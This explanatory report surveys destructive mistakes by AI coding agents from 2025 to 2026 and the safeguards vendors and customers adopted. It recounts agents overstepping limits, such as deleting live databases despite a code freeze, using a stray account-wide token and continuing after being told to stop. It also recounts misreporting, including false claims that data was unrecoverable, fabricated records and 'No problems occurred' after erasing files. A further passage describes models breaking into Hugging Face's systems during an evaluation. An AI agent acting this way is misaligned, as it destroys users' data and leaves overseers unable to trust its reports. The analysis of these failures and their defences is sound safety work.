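# Destructive mistakes by AI agents: how vendors and customers have responded

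## What coding agents are and what counts as a destructive mistake

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do work on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results until the task appears finished. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor are among the best known, and they have reached millions of users. Most of the work is programming, but people also use agents to analyse data, run servers and correct lecture notes.

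An agent that works on real files and servers can destroy them. In 2025, a Replit agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Agents from several other makers have since deleted databases, project folders and whole home directories that users meant to keep. Vendors and customers have responded with safeguards that differ considerably in what they prevent. Comparing these safeguards requires some knowledge of how an agent runs and a definition of a destructive mistake.

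### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a second program, called the harness, that runs tools for it and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness combines the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control passes to the user.

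In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic illustrates the loop with an instruction to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand; each step depends on what the last one turned up. A session may run to hundreds of steps, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 public reports of agents corrupting, losing or leaking files. ("YOLO mode" is the nickname for letting an agent act without asking.)

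The tools come in two kinds. Built-in tools do one narrow thing, such as reading a file or replacing a line in it, and the harness can check every call. The shell tool passes commands to the operating system, which lets the agent run any program on the machine. By default, it does so with the user's own privileges, so Claude can do whatever the user can do from the command line, according to Anthropic's documentation. An article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, points out that the agent also inherits the user's cloud credentials and connections to live databases.

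Someone who reads only a coding agent's closing message may miss most of what happened. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, and the message may not match it. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### Live systems, test copies, tokens and backups

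Suppose a small online shop runs its website and its database of customers and orders on rented servers. This live system, where customers order and pay, is the production environment. The shop's developer works on a second version on her laptop, called the development environment, which has the same code and a database of fifty invented orders. (Larger firms often add another copy, called staging, for final testing.) She can wipe the invented orders and rebuild the table in a minute, and she does so whenever its layout changes. The same command sent to the production database, perhaps with only the address changed, erases every order the shop has ever taken.

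She knows which is which. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab for the hosting company Railway, argues that an agent often does not know, or is mistaken, and that its interpretation of its task can drift. Railway had some reason to stress the agent's part, since an agent had just deleted a customer's database through Railway's own interface, but the point about addresses still holds.

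To reach the production servers from her laptop, the developer needs a credential. Programs usually present a token, a long string of characters that stands in for a password, and tokens differ in scope. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's broadest token gives access to everything in a customer's account, while narrower ones cover a single workspace, project, or environment within a project. Outside applications can use a separate route, acting with permissions that the user has expressly granted. If the teapot developer keeps an account-wide token in a file so that her scripts can publish new versions of the site, any agent on the laptop that finds the file can delete the live shop. If the token covered only the development environment, the server would refuse the same request.

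The shop's last resort is a backup, a copy of the data kept somewhere else. If the shop makes one every night, it loses at most a day's orders. The backup helps only if the faulty command cannot reach it and restoring from it works, which the owner may not find out until the backup is needed.

### A definition and its hard cases

A destructive mistake is a loss of data or working state that the agent causes without the user asking for it or an attacker arranging it.

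Data loss includes corruption as well as deletion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the risks of one of its coding models, describes failures that involve "deletion or corruption of data". Among the cases of confirmed harm or demonstrated attack that Zhong and colleagues classified, 44% were bad writes, in which agents replaced source files with stubs or cut them to zero bytes, and 39% were deletions. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets. Leaks can do more harm than deletions, but they fall outside the definition because the owner still has the data.

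Working state means what a system needs in order to run besides its data, such as settings, installed programs and servers. Two failures can look alike from outside when only one destroys working state. Suppose the shop's agent, asked to improve the checkout page, writes code that crashes, and the shop sells nothing for an afternoon. That is an ordinary bug, because the orders are intact and the developer can restore the old page. @IT recounts an incident at Amazon in which an engineer wanted to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon's agent Kiro, which had the permissions of a human operator, destroyed working state by deleting the live environment the tool ran on. It then began rebuilding the environment from scratch, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one of the Chinese regions.

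Bad code that damages data is harder to classify. An agent might write checkout code that overwrites the price of every past order with zero. If the agent also ran that code on the live database, it caused the loss. If a developer read the code, missed the fault and published it, she and the agent both caused the loss, and a strict count would leave the case out.

A deletion that the user asked for and later regrets does not count either, and Zhong and colleagues likewise excluded such reports. But a request covers only what the user meant by it. OpenAI warns in the system card that an instruction like "clean the folder" can mask highly destructive commands. A developer's story on Reddit, retold in Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), describes a single operation that deleted both files he wanted removed and files he didn't. He had given Claude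 Code eleven repair tasks, the last of which was to rebuild a test copy of his files. The copy contained 614 folders that were really links to his live work. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the links and removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Some 7,300 of them were supposed to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were live files, and only their loss counts as a destructive mistake here.

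Permitting an agent to delete files is also different from asking it to delete them. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer acknowledged he had been running OpenAI's agent in full-access mode when it deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had given the agent permission to delete files but had not asked it to delete those. Similarly, a user who clicks "yes" on a command without being able to see what it will do has not asked for the result.

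The hardest part can be establishing whether the agent caused the loss. Months of editing on the Swedish version of the television show *The Challenge* disappeared shortly before broadcast, and the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true if a person gave the agent access it should not have had. TV4 has kept the details private, so the agent's role remains unconfirmed.

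Attackers can cause the same damage by hiding an instruction in a web page or project file that the agent will read, a technique researchers call prompt injection. The teapot shop would lose the same orders, but the loss would reflect how well the agent resists attack rather than how often it makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection behind 21 of their 290 reports. They also counted 158 incidents separately from 49 exploits, but they were separating confirmed harm from demonstrated attacks, so a few of the 158 may still have involved an attacker.

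The most famous agent incident of 2026 falls outside the definition for a different reason. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure in July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation, so no outside attacker arranged the break-in. The models were looking for answers to a benchmark test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical postmortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, the harm was unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It had also never let these agents in, so it didn't face the decision a shop owner faces after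 an agent deletes the orders, which is whether to trust the next agent with less. The case therefore offers little evidence of what customers want after a mistake.

### Three senses of a bounded agent

People who want tighter limits on agents can mean limits on an agent's goal, authority or reach. A bounded agent has at least one of these limits set in advance, and it stops or asks before going past it.

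An agent with a limited goal stops when it has done enough. In an ordinary loop, the model itself decides when that is. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the stopping condition as Claude's own judgement that the task is complete or that it needs more information, so the limit is only as good as that judgement. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions nobody asked for, although the absolute rates remain low. Developers can also impose a cruder limit from outside, such as the cost limits in Anthropic's kit for building agents.

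Limited authority means that the agent is not allowed to do certain things it is able to do. The rule can be an instruction in the prompt ("leave the live database alone") or a setting in the harness, such as the mode in which Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command. A prompt instruction is weaker than a setting. According to eWeek, the GPT-5.6 system card warns that the model may assume an action is permitted unless someone has explicitly prohibited it, so a user who relied on the prompt alone would have to anticipate and prohibit every destructive action.

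A limit on reach keeps the agent from touching certain things, whatever it concludes about its task. The teapot shop's development-only token is one such limit. Another is the sandbox in which Codex runs commands by default, an enclosure that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes a sandbox that disables network access and confines edits to the current project. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside. The limit on reach then becomes a limit on authority, and its protection depends on how carefully the user reads the command before approving it.

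The Reddit developer's agent was authorized to work only on the test copy, but its privileges also let it change the live files, and 614 links led from the test copy to those files. If the operating system had blocked the agent from changing the live folders, the links would have done no harm.

### Why undo is not a bound

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered everything from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. This was still a destructive mistake by the definition above, although the loss was temporary. The agent did not stop or ask before deleting the files, and it could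 have done the same the next day.

Anthropic's documentation draws the same distinction. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of files, let the user reverse a change, while permissions govern what Claude may do without asking. Railway's main fix after its customer's loss was to make deletions reversible. Abdelwahab writes that every deletion through Railway's interface now waits 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. An agent with a token that grants too much access can still order the deletion.

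Undo also cannot repair some damage that a limit on what an agent can reach would prevent. Anthropic notes that its checkpoints cover changes to files and cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. Undo also cannot reverse the exposure of a secret that an agent has read. Zhong and colleagues found permanent total or partial loss in 40% of the reports where they could tell how recovery went. An agent can also destroy the means of undoing its own work. The Reddit developer kept the history of his files in Git, the standard version-control program, on the same computer, and the deletion damaged that history too. Limiting the agent's reach would have protected the history, so undo works best when combined with such a limit.

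The ability to undo mistakes can also make limits on an agent seem unnecessary, which makes it harder to tell whether buyers want agents with less freedom after such mistakes, and for how long. A firm that has lost a database might take away the agent's production token and let it run unattended all night in the test copy, which limits only what the agent can reach. It might buy better snapshots and leave the agent unchanged. Or it might choose an agent that stops and asks, and accept the delay. That last choice would be the clearest sign that the mistake had changed what the firm wants from an agent, provided the firm was still choosing the same way a year later, with the incident out of the news and a more capable model on sale.

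## The main incidents, from Replit in 2025 to the cases of 2026

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit runs a website where customers build apps and put them online by describing them to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building one. His company, SaaStr, runs an online community and events for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). A Fast Company article copied in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reported that he wanted a front end, the part of an app that users see and click on, for a database of business contacts. The Stack reported that Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

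The agent could reach the live records because Replit gave each app only one database. The preview, where Lemkin tried out changes, read from and wrote to the same tables as the live app. SaaStr later admitted that it had never thought the two might share a database.

Lemkin tried to protect the data with instructions. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and a file in the project read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. It also writes that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce, so the freeze was only an instruction in the prompt. In a post on X dated 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces, Lemkin complained that the agent was "constantly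 ignoring code freezes". He wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday", which dates it to 17 July.

Most of what is known about the next few minutes comes from the agent's replies. According to screenshots that Lemkin shared and Analytics India Magazine described, the agent saw what looked like an empty database, assumed that a "push" would be safe and ran it without permission. A push usually changes a database's tables to match the layout described in the code, and if the two disagree, it may drop a table along with every record in it. The records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies disappeared. Those totals also come from the agent's admission, as Tom's Hardware's wording makes clear, although SaaStr later repeated them as its own. None of these accounts explains why the database looked empty before the push.

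When Lemkin then asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work, and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Both statements were false. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its answer nearly prevented the recovery. The data was recovered, but the sources disagree about who did it. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while the Fast Company article credits Replit. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit said that it had restored the data from a backup and called the agent's claim a "hallucination". Within days, Replit began giving each app separate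 development and live databases.

Accounts differ on why the agent invented 4,000 people. The Register lists them among other errors that Lemkin complained of, and Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* likewise connects the fabricated data with bugs. Many retellings instead say the agent invented the people to hide the deletion, and Geeks Around Globe says it generated fake users afterward so that nothing would look wrong. The Register's version is the better one to follow because it reported what Lemkin had said about his nine days, while Geeks Around Globe condensed a story already in circulation.

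It is unclear what the eleven warnings were about. The Register prints Lemkin's remark about saying something eleven times in capitals next to the passage on the invented people, so the warnings may have concerned fake data. SaaStr's own account links them to the freeze. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the case, because the freeze and the instruction file appear in several accounts that never mention the number eleven.

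The Stack was sceptical. It pointed out that Lemkin had published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, and it thought "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built pet project. That is a fair point about the scale of the loss, but Lemkin is not the only source for the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and called it "unacceptable".

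### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had chosen Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. He had also written safety rules into the project's settings. Crane stresses this setup in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* because he expected to hear that he should have bought a better model.

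The agent was doing routine work in staging, the copy of the system used for final testing. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning that login details in one place did not match those expected in another. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space where a hosted database keeps its files, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

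The agent needed a credential for that, so it searched and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line, and he did not know that it could do more. Abdelwahab confirms, on Railway's behalf, that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane writes that this was because Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

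The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send the company instructions. The request contained the token, the operation name volumeDelete and the identifier of one volume. Railway's server checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume, without requiring confirmation or warning that it held a live database. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

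The agent's command is the best-documented step in any of the incidents. Crane, the customer, and Abdelwahab, of the supplier Railway, had plenty to argue about, but both published the same command, and Abdelwahab acknowledged that Railway's server had carried it out.

The deletion also removed the backups that Crane could see, because Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume. He restored from the newest copy he had left, which was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars that the firms had no record of renting to them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company was still billing firms that had signed up during the three lost months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

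More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway kept a second set of backups, which customers could not see, away from its main site in case of a fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab writes that the request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's dashboard. Railway recovered the database, and according to Abdelwahab the customer is back up "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery.

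Accounts of the loss therefore vary with when they were written. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) retells Crane's first post and treats the database as unrecoverable. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated and records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane's figure of 30 hours was how long he had waited for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. In the end, the incident mainly caused a weekend of emergency work for Crane and several small firms.

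The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, though sources also differ on this. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", that he was writing on a Saturday morning, and that 23 April was the day before the incident. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reproduces his post on X with the date 25 April 2026, which was a Saturday. wowhow's *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April and the OECD lists the incident under 27 April, but those are dates on which people wrote about it.

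### Claude Code, September 2026

The developer who reported his case on Reddit lost more files than anyone else in these cases, after his agent followed 614 links out of a test copy and into his live files. His is the hardest of the three main incidents to check, because every account goes back to his own post, which has since disappeared from Reddit. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives the fullest English version. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, published on 28 September, summarises TechRadar and adds no evidence of its own. TechRadar's article came five days after the post, so the post appeared no later than about 23 September.

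The developer maintained software for analysing historical stock option prices. He told Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The instruction was sensible and specific, and ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly.

The eleventh was the rebuilding of the test copy. The links in it were junctions, a Windows feature that looks like an ordinary folder but only points to another one. Opening a junction shows the files in that other folder, so to remove one safely, a program has to recognise the junction and delete only the pointer. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted the live files they pointed to, an average of nearly 80 per junction.

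The agent deleted the 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. That is more than 450 files a second, so the developer had little chance to notice and interrupt. He first learned of the deletion from the agent's message, which began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

Git would normally have made this a minor accident. But its object database, which holds the contents and history of files, was lost. The index, which lists the tracked files, survived, so Git still had a record of thousands of files that it could no longer restore. The developer had no second copy of the project on a remote service such as GitHub, and commenters criticized him harshly for it. Some suggested file-recovery software or Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps older versions of files. TechRadar does not report whether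 he tried either, so it is unknown how much, if anything, he recovered.

No company confirmed any of this, and TechRadar does not say who counted the files. The mechanism is plausible, since a careless clean-up script written by a person could delete the same files in the same way. The case is a reasonable illustration of how a deletion can spread beyond a test copy, but the exact figures deserve less weight, however many news articles repeat them.

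### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

A few days after the Replit incident, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a man named Anurag Gupta, according to Vanlightly, a software engineer who writes about data systems. TechRadar's article on the junctions also recounts what happened when Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave the personal agent OpenClaw access to her Gmail account. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) retells a Reddit post about a database hosted by the company Supabase. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* covers William Baude's lost lecture notes, a case from November 2026. The table below omits Amazon's Kiro outage because Amazon disputes that the agent was at fault.

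| Case | What the user was doing | What was lost | What came back | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Trying out the agent | Gupta's files | Not reported; the agent failed to repair the damage | Gupta, as retold by Vanlightly |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Letting the agent work on her real mailbox | Hundreds of emails, some deleted and some archived | Not reported | Yue, as retold by TechRadar |
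| Claude Opus 5 and Supabase, July 2026 | Reworking pages of a personal website | The contents of all 22 tables | Most of the data | One Reddit post, as retold by Antipov |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Unknown | The edited season | Nothing; the raw footage had survived | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster denies that AI was the cause |
| Claude and Baude, November 2026 | Updating page numbers in lecture notes | A syllabus and a year of notes | Everything, through Dropbox | Baude's own screenshots |

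Yue first tried OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, a precaution that many guides recommend. It did what she wanted, which gave her a reason to trust it with her large, real inbox. There it began deleting and archiving in bulk, and it carried on after she told it to stop. Unlike Lemkin, who gave his instructions before the agent acted, she gave hers during the deletion.

In the Supabase case, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's layout through a series of recorded changes called migrations. To compare two layouts, Prisma can replay the migrations in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent mistakenly gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it, as it does with any shadow database, and began rebuilding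 the tables from an out-of-date folder of migrations.

The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, along with its users, their reviews and their likes. Two tables, one for blog posts and one for access keys, vanished completely because the old migrations had never included them. Antipov reports that the developer could restore most of the information from backups and data that survived elsewhere. The command was for comparing layouts, so someone skimming it for the word "delete" would have found nothing alarming.

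In the television case, Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent that would have been working on a server belonging to Mastiff, the show's production company. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, and that Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Later that day, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, ruled out an AI agent "acting on its own" and named Mastiff's failed backup as the main problem. Around three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

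Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* adds that TV4's own news department at first repeated the claim about AI. These statements changed quickly, which makes the last one less convincing, but Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous and have produced no log or screenshot. Tom's Hardware could not establish what task the supposed agent had on the server. Nobody disputes that the editors must cut the season again from the raw footage, or that TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Because the agent's role is unconfirmed, a count of agent mistakes is more reliable without this case.

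Baude's case is small and unusually clear. The agent listed what it had deleted, said it had not restored the files, and asked whether he could restore them through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of stored files.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Several of these incidents became famous for what the agent wrote afterwards. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error of judgement", and it rated the severity of its conduct 95 out of 100. Crane's agent opened its reply with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and then listed the rules it had broken. Baude's agent wrote that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness". The way an agent produces such passages gives little reason to treat them as evidence of why the deletion happened, though readers and reporters have often done so.

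When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model generates the reply as it would any other message. It can draw on the log of the agent's actions and any reasoning written down along the way, but it has no separate memory of what led it to produce the destructive command. Its explanation is therefore a reconstruction from the log, written in the style of the many human apologies in its training data. Someone else who read the same log could write a similar explanation that would be about as reliable.

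The wording of the user's question also shapes the agent's answer. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the agent agreed with all of it. The reply might well have been just as contrite if the fault had been elsewhere, such as in a badly designed push command. Neutrally asking the agent to list every command it had run since noon would have been more informative.

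Some of the checkable claims in the confessions were wrong. Replit's agent insisted that the data was gone for good, but Lemkin tested this and found it false. In the same series of replies, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Nobody can test that claim in the same way, and there is no reason to think it more reliable. Crane's agent described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway then recovered the data.

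The agent's statement that it "panicked" is also hard to interpret. In a person, panic narrows attention, can show in a racing pulse or shaking hands, and explains why someone who knows better acts rashly. The agent's use of the word may accurately describe an unexpected result followed by a hasty command, but the word itself is the only evidence that a state like fear came between them. Lemkin's use of "lied" for the agent's false statement about rollback has a similar weakness. If SaaStr is right that the agent could not read Replit's documentation, the agent had no correct answer to conceal.

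Crane took the opposite view of his agent's reply. He called it "the agent on the record, in writing", and argued that it spared him from speculating about how agents fail. He is partly right. The reply quoted safety rules that matched Cursor's published instructions and his own project settings, so it is good evidence that the rules were in the prompt when the agent broke them. That matters to anyone who relies on written rules, but the reply does not explain why the rules failed. Crane's case against Railway does not depend on the reply, because it concerns the token's reach and the missing confirmation step, and Railway acknowledged both.

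The agent's reply can still be useful as a list of things to check. In it, the agent said that it had not read Railway's documentation, which a log of its actions would quickly confirm or refute. It also said that it had guessed that a staging volume would be confined to staging. This is a reasonable hypothesis because it would explain the choice of command, but the log could at most be consistent with it. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) was one of the few to advise readers at the time to take details reported by the chatbot itself "with a grain of salt".

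Press coverage has sometimes relied on an agent's own account of its mistake. In its report on Baude, Tom's Hardware contrasts his case with others in which an agent deleted files on its own initiative, and concludes that this agent seems to have deleted them by accident. The only visible evidence for that conclusion is the agent's message, which does not identify the command that removed the files or explain what the agent was trying to do when it ran the command. Those details would show whether the deletion was an accident or misplaced initiative. The same article mentions a developer whose entire profile directory Claude deleted while trying to back up the files. In that case the agent blamed a typing error, which is a better explanation than "carelessness" because anyone can check the command for one.

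Agents' reports of what they did deserve more trust than their explanations of why they did it. Agents promptly told Baude and the Reddit developer that files were gone, and gave the Supabase developer a similar warning before he had noticed anything himself. A user who learns of a deletion at once can stop working on the disk, which improves the chance of recovery. These reports can be wrong too, as when an agent wrote "No problems occurred" after erasing a file, but a user can check them by opening the folder.

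Better evidence of why an agent deleted data would start with the complete session, including every prompt, command and result. An investigator could then restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion, changing one thing at a time. If Replit's agent ran the push in most trials when the database looked empty and in almost none when it looked full, the empty result would be a cause, regardless of what the agent wrote about panic. Lemkin did not publish the material needed for this test. Crane published the command and the agent's confession, which are enough to establish what the agent did but not how often it would do it again.

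## Why agents delete what they should keep

When nobody can replay an incident, the next best way to find its causes is to compare it with many others. Zhong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared 290 reports for a paper at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, so they don't include the PocketOS deletion or anything after it.

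### How the researchers sorted the reports

Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report faults to a program's developers. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers divided the reports by how much harm each one documented into the 158 incidents of confirmed harm, the 49 demonstrated exploits and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

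The researchers read 100 reports by hand to work out categories for the damage and its causes. An AI agent then applied the categories to all 290 reports. The researchers checked its labels, compared them with their own on the first 100, and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent agreed with them, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

### What the agents did, and who noticed

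The damage figures cover all 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage leaves out reports where the answer was unknown. People who demonstrate attacks often go after secrets, so the share of leaks, 17% overall, is probably lower among the 158 confirmed incidents.

In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Some of those cases were leaks, but 15% of all cases involved system files and 14% involved the user's own files. Agents often have a good reason to leave the project folder, since programs store settings and package managers install software elsewhere. One agent corrupted the settings file while installing an MCP server, a service that offers agents a fixed set of tools. It then deleted the file, and the user lost every server configuration and token in it.

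Agents were poor at noticing the harm they had done. Where the agent's reaction is known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as made-up recovery steps. Baude's agent and the Reddit developer's agent were unusual in announcing their deletions promptly. The 21% may include agents that apologised only after the user had found the damage, because the data do not separate them from agents that apologised unprompted.

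Users did much better. About 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and about 8% never noticed, mostly because somebody had silently taken their credentials. But someone who never notices a missing file cannot report it, so any collection of reports will make the damage look easier to spot than it is.

The 40% of cases with permanent loss consist of 23% where the user lost everything affected and 17% where the user lost part of it, such as work not yet saved to Git. Another 31% were easy to reverse, often with one Git command, and 29% took real effort to reverse, such as a restore from backups. A developer who gets everything back with one command has little reason to file a report, so permanent loss is probably less common among all mistakes than among reported ones.

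### Mistakes by the model

Zhong and colleagues found the model at fault in 168 of the 290 reports. In 130 of these it chose a wrong action, in 56 it failed to follow an instruction, and in 21 it followed an attacker's instructions. A report can fall into more than one category.

The most common wrong action was pursuing the wrong goal (76 reports). One user asked Claude Code to reorganise some folders and archive any files that did not fit the new categories. Claude Code deleted those files instead, and the user lost years of teaching materials.

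In 50 reports, the model understood the task but applied it too widely. Someone asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

Incorrect use of a tool accounts for 27 reports. On Mac and Linux computers, the character "~" stands for the user's home directory. An agent tried to delete a file literally named "~" but did not mark the character as part of a name, so the command deleted the home directory. The incidents with the Reddit developer's junctions and the Supabase developer's shadow database also fit this category. In both cases the plan was sensible, but the command did something other than what the plan required.

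Ignored instructions were a factor in 38 reports. One project's rules prohibited "git stash drop", a command that erases work a developer has set aside for later. Claude Code ran it anyway and erased three days of work. Lemkin's agent ignored his code freeze in much the same way.

In another 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a session outgrows the context, the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary, which may leave out a rule. After one compaction, Claude Code disregarded a user's restrictions on Git, copied changes from the wrong branches and rewrote the project's history without permission. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a better model alone cannot solve this, because it cannot follow a rule that it no longer has. The harness could solve it by putting the rules back into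 the context after each compaction.

An agent can also destroy files while doing what the user asked, because it does not know what a command will do. The researchers tested this with 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines of code. Each contained a routine command with a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code and Copilot each caused damage in ten of the 11 tasks. Gemini caused damage in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user each time, because its sandbox had blocked the command, but did so without mentioning the hidden effect. In three of the tasks, the destructive lines were in a single readable script, and Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini all ran it. The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent what each command has changed, partly to deal with this problem.

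### Failures of the harness

The harness contributed to the incidents in 218 reports. In 77 of them, a rule covered the built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool deleted it with the shell command "rm". Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports, since a filter matches certain words and there are many ways to write a deletion command. A filter that blocks "rm" will miss "find -delete" or a line of Python that deletes the same file.

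Sandboxes appear in 41 reports, some complaining that they are too strict and others that they allow too much. A sandbox may block legitimate work, such as running a test suite, and still let the agent delete every file inside it. Fixed permissions, which contributed to 130 reports, have the same problem. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

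The counts for the model and the harness add up to 386, so at least 96 of the 290 reports involve both. This overlap is to be expected if the model picks a bad command and the harness lets it through. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate collection of 487 agent failures, also treats them as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with its credentials and tools.

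The totals of 218 cases for the harness and 168 for the model don't show which contributed to more incidents and exploits, because they include the 83 weaknesses, where no one came to harm. Complaints about too many permission prompts, for instance, are counted under the harness even though no files went missing. Depending on how many of the weaknesses involved each, the harness contributed to between 135 and 207 of the 207 incidents and exploits, and the model to between 85 and 168, so the model could have contributed to more of them than the harness.

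### The missing denominator

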